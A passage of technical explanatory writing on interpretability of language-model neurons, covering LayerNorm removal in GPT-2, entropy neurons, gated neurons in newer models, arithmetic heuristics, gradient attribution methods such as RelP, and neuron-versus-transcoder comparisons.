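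The procedure used about 500 million tokens and took around two hours on one graphics card. The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a version that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of plausible sentence endings, was 29.5%, compared with 30.0% for the version with LayerNorm. Heimersheim estimated that a loss increase of 0.05, about the size he measured on the Pile, was equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters.

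Baroni and colleagues, who include Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a penalty during training that kept the scale similar across positions. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, instead phased out all the chosen LayerNorms together. The table gives the loss on OpenWebText for each approach, with the same extra training and LayerNorm intact as a comparison:

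| Model | LayerNorm intact | All removed, Baroni and colleagues | All removed, Kanavalau and colleagues | All but the final one removed, Kanavalau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.069 | 3.058 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.772 | 2.755 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.623 | 2.628 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.531 | 2.514 |

The largest increase in loss, 0.067 for GPT-2 Small, means the correct token's probability is typically about 6% lower. Baroni and colleagues found that longer training didn't close the gap. Their GPT-2 XL also failed badly on a few unusual texts, including code full of tab characters. These texts raised its average loss on the Pile to 130, although its median loss was only slightly worse than the original model's. The version by Kanavalau and colleagues with every LayerNorm removed averaged 2.65 on the same data.

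Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final LayerNorm is harder to remove than the others. While it is present, lengthening the residual stream vector does not change the logits. Without it, a longer vector multiplies every logit, which lowers the loss whenever the correct token is already ahead. Training can therefore keep increasing the model's confidence. In small models trained on children's stories, the logits grew rapidly until the researchers added a penalty that held the scale near a fixed target.

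Models that keep the final LayerNorm are of little use for computing exact direct effects, because that is the LayerNorm the formula approximates. When the final LayerNorm is removed, subtracting a neuron's vector from the final residual stream changes each logit by exactly the predicted amount.

This is why the 49% error that Baroni and colleagues measured for attention heads disappeared. In a version with the same extra training but with LayerNorm intact, the error was 58%, so the extra training alone doesn't account for the improvement. Stolfo and colleagues found that the scale made no significant difference for random neurons. The results differ because Baroni and colleagues removed whole heads and measured one token's logit, which includes changes shared by all tokens, while Stolfo and colleagues replaced single neurons' activations with their averages and measured the loss, where shared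 changes cancel. The 49% is therefore a poor estimate of the error for a typical neuron.

Removing LayerNorm makes the calculation exact only for a neuron's direct effect on the next token's score. Its total effect remains hard to predict because attention and GELU still respond nonlinearly. Baroni and colleagues tested this with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. On 480 prompts like the "John and Mary" sentences, the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm.

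Entropy neurons stop working in GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium still had long output weights and little effect on the logits, but replacing their activations with averages no longer changed the loss. In the original model, replacing all three lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only about 0.1%. This is strong evidence that entropy neurons work through the final LayerNorm.

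The models without LayerNorm were also more confident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the typical gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy widened. Losing the entropy neurons explains only part of this. Disabling the top three entropy neurons in a version of GPT-2 Small that kept LayerNorm lowered its entropy to match that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two versions' losses still differed by about 0.06.

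Heimersheim took the small drop in performance after removing LayerNorm as evidence that holding the scale fixed probably doesn't hide important behaviour. That may be true of most behaviour, but the extra training may have let the model compensate for the removal, so the result doesn't show that the original GPT-2 makes little use of the scale. Its entropy neurons clearly do use it. A model without LayerNorm is still useful for checking a shortlist of neurons from the original, because its direct effects can be calculated exactly. But a neuron that matters only in the original may work through the scale.

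## Gated neurons, learned features and searches that count every route

In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can be large and positive but never large and negative, so each neuron pushes a given token's score mainly in one direction. Newer open models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which can add their output weights in one text and subtract them in another. The direct-effect formula still works for these neurons, but a search that relies on the sign of the output weights can misclassify a neuron that promotes a token as one that suppresses it.

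### Two inputs and two signs

A gated neuron has two sets of input weights. The model takes the dot product of each set with the normalised stream, passes one result through a curve, and multiplies it by the other:

activation = Swish(gate input) × linear input

Swish multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the input. Its curve resembles GELU's and also dips slightly below zero, to about −0.28. Llama uses Swish where Gemma uses GELU. As in GPT-2, the neuron then multiplies its output weights by the activation.

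The table shows an invented neuron whose congruence with " tea" is 6, in a text where the normalisation scale is 12:

| Gate input | Linear input | Activation | Direct effect on " tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | +2.9 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −2.9 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | −0.27 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | +0.27 |
| −10 | 2 or −2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

When the gate input is strongly positive, the sign of the linear input determines whether the neuron promotes or suppresses " tea". When the gate input is slightly negative, the effect reverses and is usually small. It can still be large enough to matter because the linear input has no fixed limit. Swish can't fall below −0.28, but a linear input of 10 could bring the activation to −2.8.

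Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves a gated neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of its congruence with a token therefore doesn't show by itself whether the neuron promotes or suppresses that token. For example, a neuron with a congruence of −6 with " tea" may promote " tea" almost every time it is active.

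### Adapting the search

A search of the output weights should check the most negative congruences in each neuron's row as well as the most positive, because they can matter as much. One way is to treat each neuron as two candidates, one for positive activations and one for negative. Kurtosis can be used as it is, since flipping the sign of the output weights doesn't affect it. Skew changes sign with the weights, so it can't separate prediction neurons from suppression neurons without information about their activations.

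In a search of running text, the formula handles the signs correctly because it multiplies the congruence by the actual activation. Llama's normalisation divides by the root mean square of the stream's entries and doesn't subtract their mean, so the calculation should leave out that step too. Three other parts of the GPT-2 search also need changing:

- The GPT-2 search counted a neuron as helping only when its activation was positive. For gated neurons, this would discard many real contributions, so it is better to keep separate totals for positive and negative activations.
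- A list of the texts with the highest activations shows only half of what a gated neuron does. The search also needs the texts with the most negative activations.
- An average activation near zero doesn't mean that the neuron is usually inactive. If its activation is 5.7 at 1% of positions and −5.7 at another 1%, the average is zero.

Gerstner and Schütze found that neuron 10972 in layer 30 of OLMo-7B, an open model with gated neurons, can either raise or lower the score of "when". Its output weights oppose "when", and its gate opens if the stream contains little of the "when" direction. If the stream also favours other words about time, the linear input is negative, so the neuron subtracts its output weights and raises the score of "when". Without those words, the linear input is positive and the neuron lowers the score further.

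One strongly negative activation came after "puts you on multiple webpages at", where the text continued with "as soon as". The neuron promoted "when", but a search that scores only the correct next token would not count this.

Another neuron, number 9634 in layer 31, shows why a search shouldn't ignore positions where the gate input is negative. Its output weights oppose "again", so a negative activation raises the score of "again". This can happen at the token "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, when the gate input is slightly negative and the linear input is positive. Gerstner and Schütze believe this is the first evidence of a language model making meaningful use of Swish's negative values.

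They chose these neurons because they expected them to be interpretable, and didn't test the effect of switching them off. The descriptions therefore show how the weights and texts correspond, but not how much the model relies on the neurons.

### Which newer neurons favour a token

Exploratory work on Llama 3.2 1B suggests that a minority of its neurons clearly favour particular tokens. Among the first 20 neurons in layer 13, the output weights of neuron 6 align with versions of "coming", those of neuron 14 with "det", and those of neuron 9 with "St". Neuron 6's largest absolute dot product with a token was 0.312, compared with 0.080 for neuron 0, whose closest tokens were unrelated fragments such as "hazi" and "unders".

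Most neurons in the layer had low values, with a long tail of much higher ones, and strongly aligned neurons were more common in later layers. This pattern resembles GPT-2's, but the calculation left out the final normalisation's gain and didn't use any activations, so it shows only which neurons might affect a token directly.

Gated neurons differ more from GPT-2's in how their input and output weights relate. Gerstner and Schütze call a neuron an enrichment neuron if it writes roughly the direction it detects, and a depletion neuron if it writes the opposite. The " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large resembles an enrichment neuron in its signal-boosting pattern.

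In all 12 gated models studied, the median cosine similarity between linear input weights and output weights was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones, so enrichment was more common earlier and depletion later. But Gurnee and colleagues' results for GPT-2 show depletion mostly in the earlier layers. Neurons found by searching a given layer of a newer model may therefore not behave like their GPT-2 counterparts.

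### Arithmetic neurons with and without a direct effect

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) combines total and direct effects to study how models answer prompts such as "226 - 68 =". It examines Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which have gated neurons, and Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which don't. The main results come from Llama3-8B, which represents each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

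The researchers first patched neurons one at a time and ranked them by total effect. For each of the four arithmetic operations, they then kept 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model, about 1.5% of the neurons there, and replaced the others in those layers with their average activations. The neurons they kept were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

They then calculated each selected neuron's direct effect on the correct answer, without dividing by the normalisation scale. This revealed two kinds of neuron:

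- **Direct heuristics** respond to a pattern in the calculation and promote answers that fit it. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 is highly active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its output weights promote those numbers.
- **Indirect heuristics** usually respond to just one of the two numbers and write information for later layers. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 responds to small numbers in additions, but its top tokens include "922", "169" and "322", which have no obvious connection with the answers.

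A direct-effect search could find neuron 12439, but its scores for neuron 10226 would say little about what that neuron contributes.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 selected neurons for each operation to at least one predefined pattern, such as a range of results or numbers divisible by 5. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95% on prompts that fit the pattern, and by less on other prompts. Like the greater-than neurons in GPT-2 Small, each of these neurons contributes a partial pattern, and the sum of these patterns produces the answer.

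The direct effects also help explain the model's mistakes. Across 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together raised the correct answer's logit slightly less. Some gap in the logit increase is unsurprising, because the model answers correctly only when the right answer has the highest logit. Still, the result suggests that having neurons that promote the answer too weakly matters more than having too few relevant neurons.

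### Using gradients to include indirect routes

Gradients can estimate the total effects of all neurons without patching each one separately. The gradient of the correct token's logit with respect to a neuron's activation measures how quickly the logit changes as the activation changes, including through effects on later layers. Multiplying this gradient by the activation estimates the effect of setting the neuron to zero.

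For example, suppose neuron A has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation directly adds 0.2 to the logit of " tea", for a direct effect of +0.6. Each unit also adds 0.5 to the input of a later neuron, B, and each unit of B's activation adds 0.4 to the same logit. B's input is 1 with A active and −0.5 without it. GELU turns these inputs into activations of 0.84 and −0.15, so removing A lowers the logit by 0.6 directly and by another 0.40 through B, or 1 in total.

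Three gradient methods estimate the indirect part differently:

| Method | How it treats B's GELU curve | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual removal | Recalculates it | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary gradient | Uses the slope at B's current input | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the slope while moving A towards zero | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| RelP | Uses output divided by input | 0.50 | 1.10 |

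Integrated gradients gives the exact answer here if it takes enough steps, but each step needs another backward pass through the model. RelP needs only one backward pass. It treats GELU as multiplication by a fixed number, which is 0.84 at B's current input. It also fixes the normalisation scales and how strongly each attention head attends to each position. These changes affect only the gradient calculation, not the model's predictions.

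Gated neurons need one more adjustment, called the half rule. If every entry in a gated neuron's input grows by 1%, its gate input and linear input each grow by 1%. With Swish treated as multiplication by a fixed number, the activation is a product of the two and grows by about 2%, so multiplying the gradient by the input would count the activation twice. The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient at the product. GPT-2 has no such product, so it doesn't need the rule.

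RelP still leaves out some indirect effects, such as when a neuron makes a later head attend to a different word. Entropy neurons would also score near zero, as they do with the direct-effect formula.

A search of running text can use a single backward pass from the summed log probabilities of all the correct tokens in a passage. Each neuron's score then includes its effects on predictions at later positions. Separating its effects on individual predictions would take one backward pass per prediction, or 1,023 for a passage of 1,024 tokens.

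### Two hundred neurons for choosing a verb

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used RelP to find small sets of neurons that control a prediction. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". The study used four sentence templates, with 300 sentence pairs per template for choosing neurons and 40 for testing them.

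The researchers kept the highest-scoring units, replaced all the others of the same kind with their averages, and measured the difference between the two verbs' logits. Their main measure was

faithfulness = (result with the chosen units − result with all units averaged) / (full model's result − result with all units averaged)

As a made-up example, if the three results were 3.3, 0.5 and 4, faithfulness would be (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5), or 0.8. The researchers also set only the chosen units to their average values, to check that the rest of the model couldn't do the task without them.

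Earlier studies had often compared learned features with individual entries of a feed-forward layer's output vector. Arora and colleagues instead used the neuron activations from before the model multiplies them by the output weights. This made the sets about 100 times smaller for similar performance, which fits the expectation that single neurons are more likely to be meaningful than single entries of the output vector.

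With integrated gradients, neurons still did somewhat worse than features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent a model's internal vectors as sums of a few learned features. With RelP, neurons did as well as the features, and about 200 neurons gave near-perfect results. The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts as two of these.

Neurons also came close to autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. But the tests used short grammatical templates, so ordinary text may need many more neurons. RelP's advantage may also depend on unit size. On a benchmark that tested whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, its average error was 0.08, the same as for a method that uses ordinary gradients.

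Arora and colleagues then applied RelP to questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, RelP found 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. Some related to Dallas or Texas, while others promoted "Austin" and were in the last two layers. A direct-effect search would be better at finding the neurons that promote "Austin" than those that supply information about Texas.

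One influential neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, had its effect through negative activations, so a search limited to positive activations would have missed it. Changing the size of its activation was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

### The greater-than task with learned features

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares neurons with learned features in GPT-2 Small. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder, which uses learned features to imitate all the feed-forward layers. Each feature takes its input at one layer but can write a different vector to that layer and every later one.

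The transcoder has 589,824 features, 16 times as many as GPT-2 Small has neurons. Goodfire trained it on 100 million tokens. Each feature has one input vector, plus an output vector for every layer it writes to, so the transcoder has about 3.4 billion weights, or 27 times as many as GPT-2 Small. Its token accuracy was 59%, which presumably means that GPT-2's top prediction stayed the same 59% of the time when the transcoder replaced its feed-forward layers.

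Goodfire calculated a feature's effect on an end year by adding up all the vectors the feature writes and taking the dot product of the sum with the year's unembedding vector. This figure differs slightly from a neuron's direct effect because a transcoder feature can write to later layers itself, whereas a neuron writes only once and affects later layers indirectly. The feature's figure may therefore include effects that would be indirect for a neuron.

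Goodfire chose features using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then tested them on about 100 start years. Several had clear connections with the task:

| Feature | Effect on the end year |
|---|---|
| 425104 | Promotes years after 12, especially after 60, largely regardless of the start year |
| 461858 | Active only for start years from 6 to 14, and promotes years from about 10 to 30 |
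| 349410 | Affects the scores only for start year 11, and promotes years around 11 |
| 399423 | Promotes even years after odd start years |
| 402486 | Active only for start years below 27, and promotes years in the same low range |

Some features resemble the greater-than neurons that Hanna and colleagues found, but others respond to much narrower ranges or have no clear role in the comparison. Feature 425104 can promote 62 even when the start year is 90. In the texts that activate it most, it favours the largest year in a sequence, which doesn't fit its measured effects.

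Goodfire suggests that looking at one feature at a time may miss interactions between features. Some of the narrow features may also have appeared because Goodfire chose features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many prompts. Goodfire picked its examples by hand and relied on attribution rather than switching features off, so the comparison doesn't show which features GPT-2's prediction depends on.

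### What each kind of unit costs

Neurons are part of the original model, so searching them avoids the extra training and reconstruction error that come with learned features. However, learned features can separate several roles of one neuron or combine the effects of many neurons. The direct-effect formula and RelP apply to both.

| Unit and score | Main cost | Main gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
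| Neuron, direct effect | Little more than running the model | Gives each neuron's share of the logit | Misses effects through later layers |
| Neuron, RelP | One backward pass per result | Includes many indirect routes | Estimates effects and fixes attention patterns |
| Cross-layer transcoder feature, direct effect | Training a second, much larger network | Can find patterns spread across neurons | Only imitates the original computation |

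Arora and colleagues argue that new feature-learning methods should include neurons as a baseline. Their results support this, but on the agreement task they compared neurons with sparse autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders. Goodfire used a transcoder on GPT-2, but didn't measure how many of its features were needed to reproduce the greater-than behaviour. A fair comparison would use the same GPT-2 prompts and removal test for neurons and transcoder features.
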